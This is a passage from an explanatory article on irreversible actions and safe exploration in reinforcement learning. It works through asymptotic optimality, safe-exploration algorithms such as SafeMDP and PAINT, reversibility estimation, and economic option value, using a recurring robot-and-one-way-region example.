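Bartlett and Tewari write that regret guarantees for general MDPs are impossible "unless we modify our criterion". One popular modification is asymptotic optimality. Let h be everything that has happened so far, V*(h) the best discounted value that any policy could still obtain from there, and V^π(h) the value that the agent's own policy π will obtain. Both are rescaled to a figure per step. The agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment under consideration,

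V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 as time passes.

The strong version requires the gap to go to zero with probability 1, while the weak version requires this only of the gap's average over time. Leike and colleagues proved that the expected gap goes to zero for Thompson sampling, even when the environment is not an MDP and the agent sees only part of it.

The result sounds like a solution to Heaven or Hell. It isn't, because V*(h) starts from wherever the agent now stands, after any mistakes it has made. The difference is easy to see for the robot, with γ close to 1 and the passage left out:

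| What the robot does | Case | Loss per step against the best policy from the start | Loss per step against the best policy from where it now is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays home forever | Good | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Stays home forever | Bad | 0 | 0 |
| Enters | Good | 0 | 0 |
| Enters | Bad | 0.4 | 0 |

By the measure in the last column, a robot that always enters is optimal in both cases. The highest reward available inside the bad region is 0.1, so a robot that gets 0.1 there is doing as well as possible. The cautious robot fails by this measure because in the good case it could still enter and never does.

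Leike and colleagues warn that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps, and that an asymptotically optimal agent even has to explore all of them "because they might contain hidden treasure".

To obtain sublinear regret as well, they add a recoverability condition similar to Dai's. If an agent follows the worst policy for a long time and then switches to the best one, it must still be able to obtain almost as much value from then on as if it had followed the best policy all along. The robot's bad case fails this condition too.

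Without recoverability, even a fully informed agent can have linear regret if it discounts the future. With γ = 0.95, for instance, the robot stays home even in the good case and falls behind by 0.3 per step forever.

Some papers call the comparison in the last column a kind of regret. Plaut and colleagues point out that such definitions evaluate the reference policy on the states the agent visited, without accounting for whether the reference policy would have reached better ones. A bound on "regret" is therefore reassuring about irreversible mistakes only if the reference policy follows its own path from the start.

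### Curiosity and the cat

An agent that is asymptotically optimal in both of the robot's cases has to enter the region. If it never entered in the good case, it would keep getting 0.3 less per step than it still could by entering. The two cases look the same from home, so it enters in the bad case as well. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) extended this kind of reasoning to agents that must cope with every computable environment.

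Their main theorem is that, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either make the event happen or reach a point after which the event is inaccessible. An event is accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognizable situation from which following a fixed plan for a fixed number of steps would bring the event about with at least some fixed probability ε. Otherwise it is inaccessible.

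The theorem's one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, is that the agent's value never gets arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1. Maximal rewards may still occur infinitely often, as long as they don't fill nearly all of the period that counts most toward the agent's value. The robot's world satisfies this assumption because even the good cycle includes rewards of 0.8 and 0.6.

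The first step of the proof is that the agent tries every plan infinitely often in any situation it keeps returning to. Suppose instead that it carries out some plan there only finitely many times, say five. Now consider a second environment that is identical to the true one until the agent carries out the plan a sixth time, after which every reward is maximal forever. The agent never makes the sixth attempt, so it sees the same things in both environments and behaves the same way. In the second environment, it repeatedly passes up a chance of maximal reward. Its value stays clearly below 1, by No Heaven, while the best available value is 1. The gap never closes, so the agent isn't asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the assumption that it is asymptotically optimal in every environment considered. Cohen and colleagues prove this for one-step plans and then extend it one step at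 a time to plans of any length.

If the event stays accessible, the agent carries out the relevant plan infinitely often, and each attempt has at least an ε chance of causing the event. The probability that n separate attempts all fail is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.01, this bound is about 37 percent after a hundred attempts and 0.004 percent after a thousand.

In the robot's case, the event is "the robot enters the region". While the robot is at home, it can cause this event with certainty at any step, and the event can become inaccessible only by happening. A strongly asymptotically optimal robot therefore enters the region, even if the region is bad.

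The title comes from the event "the agent gets destroyed". Cohen and colleagues leave destruction undefined because the theorem holds for any definition that can be made precise. Destruction could mean that all later rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect anything. If destruction instead becomes inaccessible, they call the agent incapacitated. They reason that a capable agent in the real world, such as a person or an autopilot, nearly always has some way to destroy itself, and would have to lose much of its ability to act before it could no longer do so.

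This interpretation is more debatable than the theorem. Moving permanently to a very safe place, or getting others to protect it from itself, could also leave an agent unable to destroy itself. These outcomes are mathematically equivalent to paralysis, so a one-way region with a high gain and no hazards would count as "incapacitation", even though the agent should want to be there.

The theorem also gives no time scale, so an agent might survive for a very long time before it makes a fatal attempt. It covers dangers that keep recurring, while the Heaven or Hell argument covers a single unmarked fork. For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, the theorem shows only that the event happens or that the opportunities for it stop making up a steady share of the agent's time. But the No Heaven assumption matters less than it seems to, because the asymptotically optimal agents that Cohen and colleagues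 review, including Thompson sampling, try everything whether or not the assumption holds.

The theorem's most important limit is that it covers only agents that have to do well in every computable environment, including bizarre ones in which a sixth attempt at something pointless opens the gates of heaven. It does not apply to an agent that can rule such environments out or that accepts the risk of missing them. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tested it and accepted that he might be missing something.

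AIXI is an exception because it may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified Bayesian agent that has two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The safe action gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that it always gives 0. At the first step, trying it once has an expected value of about 0.59 per step, so the agent should experiment. If it tries again at step 100 and gets 0, it assigns a probability of 102/103 to the action always giving 0. Another attempt then has an expected value of at most 0.46, so the agent never tries again and would not find out if the action started giving 1 at step 200. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable behaviour for an agent in a dangerous world, and they propose a different agent, Mentee, that leaves its exploring to a mentor.

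### What an agent can still learn without a full map

Trial and error can still succeed in some environments that are not communicating. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) addresses the problem Ortner described, in which an agent wastes time on states it can't reach. Such states are common because designers often list more states than can occur. In Taxi, a standard test problem, each state consists of the taxi's position, the passenger's position and the destination, and 100 of the 500 combinations are unreachable from any starting position. UCRL keeps trying to reach them and has linear regret.

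Their algorithm, TUCRL, limits this optimism. Once it has tried an action in a given state more than √(t/(S·A)) times, where t is the number of steps so far, it rules out the possibility that the action leads from there to a state it has not yet seen. The threshold rises with t, so the algorithm occasionally allows for that possibility again. If S·A is 100, the threshold is ten attempts after 10,000 steps and a hundred after a million. Fruit and colleagues proved that the regret eventually grows no faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors, and that it depends on the diameter of the reachable part alone. In their Taxi experiment, TUCRL learned the task, while UCRL's regret kept growing linearly.

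Fruit and colleagues describe TUCRL as able to explore efficiently in any finite MDP without prior knowledge, but in a multichain MDP the guarantee assumes that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach. The environment may contain any number of separate regions, as long as the agent can't enter them. The robot's world doesn't meet this assumption. A robot running TUCRL at home would never have tried the passage, so the algorithm would still assign it an optimistic value, and the robot would enter it.

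Uncertainty about which states an agent can reach lowers the reward it earns, even when it can go back. Fruit and colleagues consider an agent in a state x with two actions. One gives a reward of 0.5 and keeps the agent at x. The other gives no reward and leads with an unknown probability ε to a state y, where the agent can earn 1 per step. The agent should keep trying for y if ε is positive, but every attempt is wasted if ε is zero.

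They proved that no algorithm can both find y within a time that grows only as a power of 1/ε, for every positive ε, and keep its regret down to a power of log T when ε is zero. Roughly, the agent needs about 1/ε attempts to reach y. If it has to succeed within about 1/ε² steps for every positive ε, then it must have made about √T attempts by step T. When ε is zero, every attempt fails and adds 0.5 to the regret, so regret grows at least as fast as √T.

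These losses are still small compared with the loss from a harmful trap. After a million steps, √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14, leaving out constant factors, while the robot's unavoidable loss is about 171,000. The agent at x can go back to the rewarding action after any failed attempt, but the robot has only one attempt.

An algorithm could achieve logarithmic regret when y is unreachable, but it would then have to stop trying to reach y too early in some environments where y is only hard to reach. Fruit and colleagues calculate that its regret could stay linear for a number of steps exponential in the diameter, which here is 1/ε. If ε is 1 percent, that is on the order of e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³ steps. They conclude that an algorithm should be designed for good performance within a realistic time rather than for a better growth rate in the limit.

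## What does an agent lose by never acting irreversibly?

Since the robot has only one attempt, a designer may decide to forbid it. A robot that may never take an irreversible action stays at home in both cases. This is the best policy in the bad case, but in the good case the robot collects 0.3 units less per step forever. Over a million steps it collects 500,000 units instead of 799,992.

In the worst case, the ban loses more per step than entering with probability 3/7, which loses at most 0.171, but less than always entering, which can lose 0.4. The loss also depends on how far ahead the robot looks. With γ = 0.99, the ban loses about 22 of a possible 72 units in the good case, but with γ = 0.95 it loses nothing, because the robot would have stayed at home anyway.

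Many methods for safe exploration ban irreversible actions. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) describes earlier work on environments with irreversible moves, in which the agent explores only the part where it can always get back. The methods differ in how they recognise an irreversible action and in whether a high enough reward can ever justify one.

### Exploring only where the agent can return

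A careful skier does not go down into a valley that has no lift. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, turned this habit into a mathematical constraint. Their agent doesn't know exactly where its actions lead, so it holds a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible environment. It leaves a home state s₀ and explores until a recall, which comes with probability 1 − γ at every step. Then it switches to a return policy. The exploring policy is δ-safe if some return policy satisfies

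P(the agent gets back to s₀ after the recall) ≥ δ.

The probability accounts for the agent's uncertainty about the environment, chance events and the time of the recall. Among the δ-safe policies, the agent picks the one with the highest sum of reward and exploration bonus, which is an extra reward for visiting places it knows little about.

The agent has to choose its return policy without knowing which environment it is in. Suppose the way home from some state is left in one possible environment and up in another, the two environments are equally likely, and a wrong turn cannot be undone. The agent is certain that a way home exists, but it has only a 50% chance of finding it.

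Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Their proof builds a logic puzzle into the agent's way home. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each naming three conditions, at least one of which must be true. For each clause, the way home has three gates side by side, and each gate opens if its condition is true. The agent doesn't know which conditions are true, and it has some chance of getting home only if some combination of true and false conditions opens at least one gate for every clause. Anyone who could always tell whether the agent has a chance could therefore solve every such puzzle.

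The algorithm therefore uses a stricter test that is easier to compute. The test replaces the many possible environments with their average and subtracts a penalty for each uncertain move. In a grid world where a move succeeds with probability q, the penalty is 2q(1 − q), about twice what is necessary. The agent first computes the best policy for returning, then the best exploring policy that passes the test. Every policy that passes is δ-safe, but the test also rejects some δ-safe policies.

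Moldovan and Abbeel tried this in a simulation of a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, using height data from a satellite. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could enter places it couldn't leave. They measured how much it learned in 15,000 steps by how far the entropy, or uncertainty, of its height map fell. Entropy fell by 7,680 at a safety level of 0.98, by 12,660 at 0.90 and by 35,975 at 0.70. With an ordinary explorer that had no safety constraint, it fell by only 3,214, because the rover soon got stuck in a crater.

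So even the most cautious rover learned more than twice as much as the unconstrained one. But the test favours caution, because the rover was meant to map as much ground as possible and a crater contains little of it. If the most valuable site had been on the crater floor, the same rule would have kept the rover away from it.

Lowering δ doesn't solve this problem, because δ concerns only the agent's chance of getting back. The robot's chance of returning through the passage is zero, whether the region gives a reward of 0.8 per step or 800. The definition alone would let a robot with δ = 0.9 enter with probability 0.1, but the algorithm prevents this by taking the safest action whenever its plan mixes several.

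### Growing a set of safe states

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) avoids the heavy computation by checking separately whether a state is dangerous and whether the agent can return from it. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes that the agent knows where every action leads but not which states are dangerous. Each state has an unknown safety value, which the agent can measure with some noise, and the agent must keep to states whose value is above a threshold. Neighbouring states have similar values, so measuring one also gives evidence about those nearby.

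SafeMDP starts from a small set of states that the designer knows to be safe. It adds a new state only if

- the measurements so far show that its safety value is above the threshold,
- the agent can reach it in one step from the current set, and
- the agent can get from it back to the current set through safe states.

The algorithm then takes more measurements and repeats this until it finds nothing more to add. Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the agent never visits a state below the threshold and eventually finds the whole safely reachable region, up to a chosen accuracy. The exploration guarantee applies only to states from which the agent can return.

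The SafeMDP test used a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars with a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover couldn't leave. SafeMDP explored more than 80 percent of the safely reachable area within 525 rounds. A version without the return condition soon got stuck. A version that checked for a way back but ignored the slopes crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move. The full algorithm went round the crater and never entered it.

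In the robot's world, the safe set would contain only home and would never grow. The first state of the passage may be safe, and the robot can reach it in one step, but it can't return from there. The rewards in the region don't change this result. Even a designer who already knew that the region was good couldn't include both home and the region in the initial set, because SafeMDP requires every state in that set to be reachable from every other.

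SafeMDP needs a map of where actions lead. Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues remove this requirement in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*. They assume that similar actions in similar states have similar results, and that the designer knows a limit on how quickly the results can change. From the moves it has already made, the agent works out every possible result of an untried move. It makes the move only if it could certainly get back to where it started from every one of those results. If the assumed limit is right, the agent never gets stuck, whereas SafeMDP guarantees this only with high probability.

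In one simulation by Bıyık and colleagues, a robot jumps along a line with mud at both ends. The mud shortens its jumps, and at a distance of 9 from the centre the robot can't move at all. A robot that jumped at random got stuck after a few jumps, while the safe explorer kept expanding its range. In a second simulation, on hilly ground, neither the safe explorer nor any method they compared it with found the whole safe range within 600 actions. Both simulations have only one dimension, and they warn that the number of states to check grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

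Their definition could allow an agent to enter a good one-way region in a limited case. A state counts as safe if the agent can get from it to the initial safe set, which doesn't have to be where the agent is now. If the designer included the region in that set, the passage into it would count as safe. As stated, the algorithm excludes this by requiring known paths between all the initial states, though Bıyık and colleagues write that it can also run without them, perhaps less efficiently. Even then, somebody would have to know beforehand that the region was good.

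Recent successors keep the return condition. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) adds a state to its safe set only if the agent can reach it and leave again. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends the condition to environments where random events can take the agent off its planned route, and requires that the agent still have a safe path back when this happens.

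### Learning which actions are irreversible

An agent may also have to learn from experience which actions it can reverse. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) train a neural network to predict which of two observations came first. Recordings always show a glass whole before it is broken, but they show a bouncing ball in the air before it is on the floor about as often as after. If the network assigns a very high probability to one order, Grinsztajn and colleagues treat the change from the earlier observation to the later one as irreversible.

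The method estimates each action's reversibility as the probability that the original state comes after the resulting state, given that both occur. This estimate is provably at least half the probability that the agent returns to the original state under its current policy. If the estimate is 0.05, for example, the agent returns with probability at most 0.1.

A low estimate may reflect the agent's habits, though, because another policy might find a way back. An agent that always goes to the kitchen before the garden might conclude that it can't return to the kitchen. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce this risk by having the agent vary its behaviour. They prove that if the agent takes every action with probability at least ρ and can undo an action in K steps, the estimate for that action is at least ρᴷ/2. This bound is weak when undoing takes many steps. Ferret's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware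 Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows a puzzle-game move that takes 17 actions to reverse. With ρ = 0.05, the bound is about 4 × 10⁻²³, so the theorem doesn't rule out the network mistaking the move for an irreversible one.

The robot would also need data from inside the passage to train its network, because the home loop doesn't include those states. Recordings from other robots could supply this data, and Grinsztajn and colleagues suggest training on earlier data when the agent has to be safe from its first step.

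Estimates of how reversible an action is can be used in two ways. A filter rejects any action whose estimated reversibility is below a threshold and makes the agent pick again until it finds one above it. A penalty reduces the reward for an irreversible action but leaves the agent free to take it.

The filter works very well in Cartpole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Ferret reports that, with a suitable filter, an agent choosing its moves at random reached the maximum score of 50,000 steps. DQN and M-DQN, two standard learning algorithms, typically scored less than 3,000 without one. In this task an irreversible action usually means the pole is about to fall, so the filter blocks almost nothing the agent would want to do.

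Sokoban, by contrast, often requires irreversible actions. The player pushes boxes onto targets in a warehouse and can't pull them, so a box in a corner stays there. Only about 1 percent of actions are irreversible, but Ferret estimates that about half of all levels require at least one of them, for instance because a target is next to a wall. A filter that blocked every irreversible action would make those levels impossible to solve. An agent trained with the penalty solved virtually all levels, and it got stuck less often than the same agent without the penalty.

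The penalty therefore allows some good irreversible actions. In the robot example, each of the ten steps from home to the region is irreversible. If each has a penalty of c, the robot loses 10c by entering, in addition to the 8 units it loses on the way. In the good case, it makes up 0.3 per step, so it should enter if it has more than about (8 + 10c)/0.3 steps left. With discounting, the condition is roughly γ¹⁰ > (0.5 + c)/(0.8 + c).

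| Penalty for each irreversible step | Remaining steps needed for entry to pay | Discount factor needed for entry to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 0.954 |
| 1 | 60 | 0.982 |
| 10 | 360 | 0.9972 |
| 100 | 3,360 | 0.9997 |

A fixed penalty for entering the region doesn't change the gain, because the robot incurs it only once, on entry. A robot that knows its environment and maximizes only the gain will therefore make the right choice in both cases, whatever the penalty. For the same reason, a fixed penalty doesn't protect an optimistic robot that doesn't know its environment. If the robot assumes that the region gives the maximum reward forever, it expects to make up for any penalty eventually, so it enters the bad region too.

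The Sokoban agent avoided this problem because it played a new level in each episode, whereas the robot has only one environment to learn in. A bad push ruined only that level, so over a hundred million training steps the agent could learn which irreversible pushes were worth the penalty.

### A penalty that no reward can outweigh

Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, use a penalty that never ends. The paper considers robots that practise a task for a long time with little supervision and may, for example, knock an object off the table, which a person then has to put back. Their method, PAINT, counts a state as reversible if it belongs to the same connected part of the environment as the starting state. The agent receives the normal reward while it stays in reversible states. Once it leaves them, every reward is R_min − ε, where R_min is the lowest reward in the environment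 and ε is positive.

For deterministic environments, they proved that every action leading to a reversible state then has a higher value than every action leading to an irreversible one, under any policy and for any positive ε. The proof is short. After an irreversible action, the agent receives R_min − ε at every step, so the action is worth exactly

(R_min − ε)/(1 − γ).

After a reversible action, the agent receives at least R_min for the first step and at least R_min − ε at every later step. The reversible action is therefore worth at least ε more.

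This theorem excludes the good region by construction. In the robot's world the lowest reward is 0. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, PAINT assigns a value of −10 to entering and 50 to staying at home. The true value of entering in the good case is about 72, but PAINT discards the region's rewards before comparing the two options. The robot would stay at home even if the home loop gave no reward and the region gave 1,000 per step.

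Xie and colleagues explicitly assume that the best policy never leaves the connected part of the state space that contains the start. This is reasonable for their purpose, because a robot that finished its task in a place it couldn't leave would need somebody to reset it after every success, and so couldn't practise alone. Under that assumption the agent loses nothing by staying in that part, but a designer who uses the penalty elsewhere has to check that the assumption still holds.

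When random events can affect the outcome, the guarantee needs stronger conditions. With γ = 0.99, an action counts as irreversible under the guarantee only if it has less than a 1 percent chance of leading to a reversible state, and ε may have to be large.

PAINT also has to learn which states are reversible, which takes few checks by a person. If one state in a run is irreversible, all later ones are too, so the person can find the first irreversible state by repeatedly checking the middle of the remaining stretch. For a run of 100,000 steps, this takes about 17 checks. In a simulated maze with trenches, the method needed about 3,260 checks for 200,000 states. In tasks where a robot arm moved objects, it needed about 100 resets during three million steps of training, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods.

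In the maze, the trained classifier correctly labelled the path to the goal as reversible, but it labelled everything else as irreversible, including places the agent could easily have returned from. Xie and colleagues regard this as an advantage because the agent wasted no time there, but it also shows that a learned ban can cover much more than irreversible actions. If one of those places had contained a better goal, the agent would have had little reason to look for it.

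Other penalties, such as relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, depend on how much an action reduces what the agent could do later. Designers use them mainly when the reward may be wrong.

### Undoing the action instead

If the agent could undo its actions, it wouldn't need a ban. In *Learning to Undo*, Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) describe a program that estimates how often the agent gets back to a state within a few steps of taking an action there, and subtracts a penalty if this is rare. The program also puts the agent back in its previous state when the result of an action looks much worse than the agent expected.

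In CliffWalking, a standard test problem, the agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, and a fall subtracts 100 points from its score and sends it back to the start. With the method, falls dropped from 2.2 to 0.004 per episode, and the average score rose from −400 to −180. In Taxi, another standard problem, illegal attempts to pick up or drop off a passenger fell from 110 to 0.07 per episode, and the average score rose from −1,653 to −567.

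All of the improvement came from the rollback. The rollback alone scored −175 and −552, slightly better than the full method. The reversibility penalty alone scored −428 and −1,686, worse than no protection.

It is hard to tell from these results whether the agent learned to be careful. In Taxi, the program undid 111.5 moves per episode, almost the same as the number of illegal moves the ordinary agent made, so the agent apparently kept attempting them. The average scores that Sorstkins and colleagues report also match their other figures only if undone moves did not lower the score. Neither problem contains a harmful trap, because a fall only sends the agent back to the start and an illegal pick-up leaves the taxi where it was.

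A rollback would let the robot leave the region, but the program would have to restore a saved copy of the situation at home. Undoing one step would leave the robot inside, because it has taken eleven steps by the time it receives its first reward there. With a saved copy, the robot could go in, collect one reward of 0.1, and return at once. It would lose 5.4 units compared with eleven steps on the home loop, and it would know which case it was in. Restoring a saved situation is easy in a simulator, but a physical robot at the bottom of a slope can't do it.

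Software agents are somewhere in between. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents built on language models can change course during a task, separates what the agent knows from what it has changed in the world. A program can always delete the agent's recent information, but it can reverse only some of the agent's effects on the world. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes that developers label the actions of such agents by how reversible they are. It also describes POLAR, a system that searches for a series of actions that would undo a proposed action, and rejects that action if its reversibility is below a threshold. POLAR is another filter and has the same weakness, since an agent under a strict version of the rule could draft a contract but never sign it.

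### When is a ban worth its price?

The best argument for banning irreversible actions is that the agent can often follow the ban using information it already has. The robot can check on a map whether the passage leads back, but it can't tell from home whether the region is good. A designer who can answer only the first question may reasonably base a simple rule on it and avoid estimating the rewards beyond the boundary.

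An agent that never enters one-way regions loses little if most of them are bad. Suppose one region in ten is like the good case and the rest are like the bad case. A robot that never enters loses an average of 0.03 per step, while one that always enters loses 0.36. The ban can also speed up learning, as it did on Mars, because an agent that gets stuck early sees very little of its environment.

However, the experiments make bans look better than they would be in general. In Cartpole and on Mars, nearly everything irreversible was a failure, because the researchers chose tasks in which the agent succeeds by staying mobile. The main exception is Sokoban, where a strict ban would rule out about half of the levels. A ban is also a poor choice in environments like the one in which nine of ten equally promising cycles lie beyond the boundary, since it would keep the agent from the best cycle nine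 times out of ten.

The size of the rewards matters as well as how often regions are good. Suppose again that one region in ten is good, but that a good region gives a reward of 100 per step. The ban now loses an average of 9.95 per step, while always entering still loses 0.36. If no reward is negative, a robot that leaves home can never lose more than the 0.5 per step it received there, but there is no such limit on what it can miss by staying. The ban does better if a bad region can do serious damage. With a reward of −100 per step in the bad regions and 0.8 in the good ones, always entering would lose about 90 per step on average, and the ban would again lose only 0.03.

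A strict ban may also be impossible to follow. In a weakly communicating environment, the agent may start in a state that every action leaves for good, so the ban would forbid every action even though none is harmful. Real machines have a similar problem, because nearly everything they do carries a small risk of permanent breakdown. Moldovan and Abbeel point out that guaranteeing that the agent can return is too strict a requirement in most environments, and on the Martian terrain a safety level of 1.0 was not possible.

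Designers therefore have to tolerate some risk, and small risks add up. Turchetta and colleagues note that their experiments, like those of Moldovan and Abbeel, aimed for safety at each step, not over the whole run. An agent that took a 2 percent risk of getting stuck at every step would probably be stuck after 35 steps. Most steps carry far less risk than the limit allows, but a safety level of 0.98 per step doesn't mean the agent has a 98 percent chance of getting through the whole run.

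One advantage of a ban is that the designer can lift it later, whereas the robot can never leave the region once it enters. If the ban lasts for the first thousand steps, the robot gives up 300 units of reward in the good case. It gives up 0.3 per step forever only if the designer never lifts the ban, regardless of what the robot or anyone else learns about the region.

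## How confident should an agent be before it enters?

A designer who plans to lift the ban one day needs a standard for when the robot may go in. Let p be the probability that the region is good, given everything the robot knows. Suppose first that the robot has to choose now, with a long run ahead of it and no chance to learn more. Entering has an expected gain of 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) and staying has a gain of 0.5, so the robot breaks even when

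0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.5, which gives p = 4/7, or about 57 percent.

In general, if staying out of a good region loses G per step and entering a bad one loses L, the robot should enter when p is above L/(G + L). If the bad region gave a reward of 0.49 per step, almost as much as home, a probability of 3 percent would be enough. If it gave −100, the robot would need 99.7 percent.

When p is 4/7, the robot expects to lose 0.171 per step whichever option it picks, compared with a robot that knows which case it is in. No other value of p leads to a higher expected loss. This is also the lowest limit on expected loss that a robot with no beliefs about which case it is in could guarantee by hedging.

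The robot needs a higher probability when fewer steps remain, because the ten steps it spends in the passage without reward are then a larger share of the time left. It needs 58 percent with 1,000 steps left, 65 percent with 100, and 81 percent with 40.

### What waiting is worth

At p = 0.6 the robot is above the bar. Entering has an expected gain of 0.52, slightly more than the 0.50 at home. But suppose somebody offers to inspect the region and report truthfully. The robot could then enter if the region is good and stay home if it isn't, for an expected gain of

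0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68.

Over 1,000 steps, the inspection is worth about 160 units of reward to the robot, so it should wait for the report unless getting the report would lose it more reward than that.

Let the inspection take one step and cost c units, with T steps left. Waiting for it loses c, plus 0.3 for the delay if the region is good, and saves about 0.4T if the region is bad. The robot should therefore enter without an inspection only if

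c + 0.3p > (1 − p)(0.4T + 1).

For c = 10 and T = 1,000, this requires p to be above 97.4 percent. Below about 3.4 percent, the region is too unlikely to be good to justify an inspection. Between those two values, the robot should order the inspection. The figure of 4/7 affects the decision only if the inspection costs more than about 170 units.

Economists worked out this effect in the 1970s for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in the same year, showed that a planner who expects to learn more should be more reluctant to develop a wild area. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the simplest version. A planner can develop a tract of land now or later but can never restore it, and the benefits become known between the two periods. One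 planner waits for the news and then picks the better option. Another picks the option with the better expected benefits in advance. If both leave the land alone in the first period, the difference between their prospects is the option value:

E[max{develop, preserve}] − max{E[develop], E[preserve]}.

This difference is never negative, since the first planner could ignore the news and do what the second does. For the robot at p = 0.6, it is 0.68 − 0.52 = 0.16 per step. The result doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, because it holds even when the planner only adds up money.

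The option value is zero if no possible report would change the decision. For example, if the bad region gave a reward of 0.55, the robot would enter either way. The option value is also zero if waiting provides no new information, and then the robot's loss grows in proportion to time, as in Heaven or Hell.

It is easy to apply the option value wrongly. Suppose p = 0.95. Entering now has an expected gain of 0.765, which is 0.265 more than staying home forever, while the option value is only 0.02. Comparing 0.265 with 0.02 seems to favour immediate entry. But a robot that waits for a free inspection expects 0.785, so it should wait. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains the mistake. The robot doesn't give up the 0.265 by waiting, because it can still enter later. He calls the worth of being able to act later, even without news, the simple option value, and shows that acting now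 is best only if

net value of acting now or never > option value of learning + simple option value.

In a long run, the simple option value here is also about 0.265, so even a very small benefit from learning is enough to justify a short wait by the robot.

Fisher argued that this option value is the same as the value of being able to postpone a project in Dixit and Pindyck's theory of business investment. Traeger shows that the two can differ. If the robot has 1,000 steps left and p = 0.99999, the news is worth 0.004 units and one step of delay loses 0.3. The robot should therefore go in at once, so the option to postpone is worth nothing, although learning still has a small positive value.

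### When the prospect of learning favours acting now

The passage might not stay open. Suppose a free and perfect inspection is on its way, but the passage will still be open when the report arrives only with probability s. Waiting then has an expected gain of 0.5 + 0.3ps, and the robot should enter at once if

p > 0.4/(0.7 − 0.3s).

| Chance that the passage is still open after the inspection | Enter at once if p is above |
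|---|---|
| 0 | 57% |
| 50% | 73% |
| 90% | 93% |
| 99% | 99% |
| 100% | never, apart from the cost of delay |

If the passage is certain to close, staying out is as irreversible as entering, because the robot won't get another chance to enter. If it might stay open, waiting can be right even when the robot will probably miss its chance. At p = 0.6, entering now is only slightly better than never entering, so the robot should wait unless the passage is more than 8/9 likely to close.

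Climate policy has a similar conflict. A society can't quickly remove excess carbon dioxide once it has emitted it, but it also can't recover the money it spends on equipment to cut emissions if the damage turns out to be small. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) describes a model by Kolstad in which controls on emissions can't be relaxed later. In his model, the prospect of learning is a reason against precaution now.

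Gollier and colleagues also found a subtler exception, which concerns how much to do rather than whether to do it. In their model, a society consumes a possibly toxic product in two periods. Any damage comes in the second period, in proportion to what has accumulated. Between the two periods, scientists learn more about the toxicity. They ask whether society should consume less in the first period because it expects that research.

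Two effects pull in opposite directions. Better information will let society adjust its later consumption, which makes it better off on average and so more willing to consume now. But its later consumption will also vary more, depending on what the scientists find, and a cautious society saves against such swings. Gollier and colleagues proved that the second effect can win only if prudence is at least twice risk aversion:

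−v‴/v″ ≥ 2 · (−v″/v′),

where v is the utility of second-period consumption and the primes denote derivatives. Risk aversion measures how strongly someone dislikes a gamble, and prudence how much more they save when their future becomes riskier. For the utility functions economists use most, the condition means that relative risk aversion must be below 1. Published estimates run from 0.1 to 100, so the evidence hardly settles the matter.

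In their numerical examples with a relative risk aversion of 0.5, moving from no new information to the most informative research considered lowered first-period consumption from 10 to 4. Consumption fell below 2 when society also couldn't remove the accumulated product. With a relative risk aversion of 2, better information raised consumption if the product could be removed. If it couldn't, consumption fell at some levels of information and rose at others.

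Later work suggests that such exceptions are less common than economists had thought. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the original result often holds when investment can be any size and benefits are nonlinear. They add in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* (2005) that the result fails when the decision maker is very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another.

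The robot's case is simpler than any of these. It either enters or doesn't, and its total reward is the sum of its individual rewards. Arrow and Fisher's result therefore applies as long as the passage stays open. An agent that decides how much of a scarce resource to use up, with diminishing returns, may be closer to Gollier's society.

### Buying evidence one reading at a time

A perfect inspection is rarely available. Suppose the robot can instead read a noisy signal from home. Each reading is either "good" or "bad" and is correct 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. The robot gives up 0.5 in reward for each reading, because it spends one step away from the home loop.

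A "good" reading is 0.7/0.3 = 7/3 times as likely if the region is good as if it is bad. By Bayes' rule, each "good" reading multiplies the odds that the region is good by 7/3, and each "bad" reading divides them by 7/3. The final odds therefore depend only on the starting odds and the lead, which is the number of "good" readings minus the number of "bad" ones. From even odds, seven "good" and four "bad" readings give a lead of three and odds of about 12.7 to 1.

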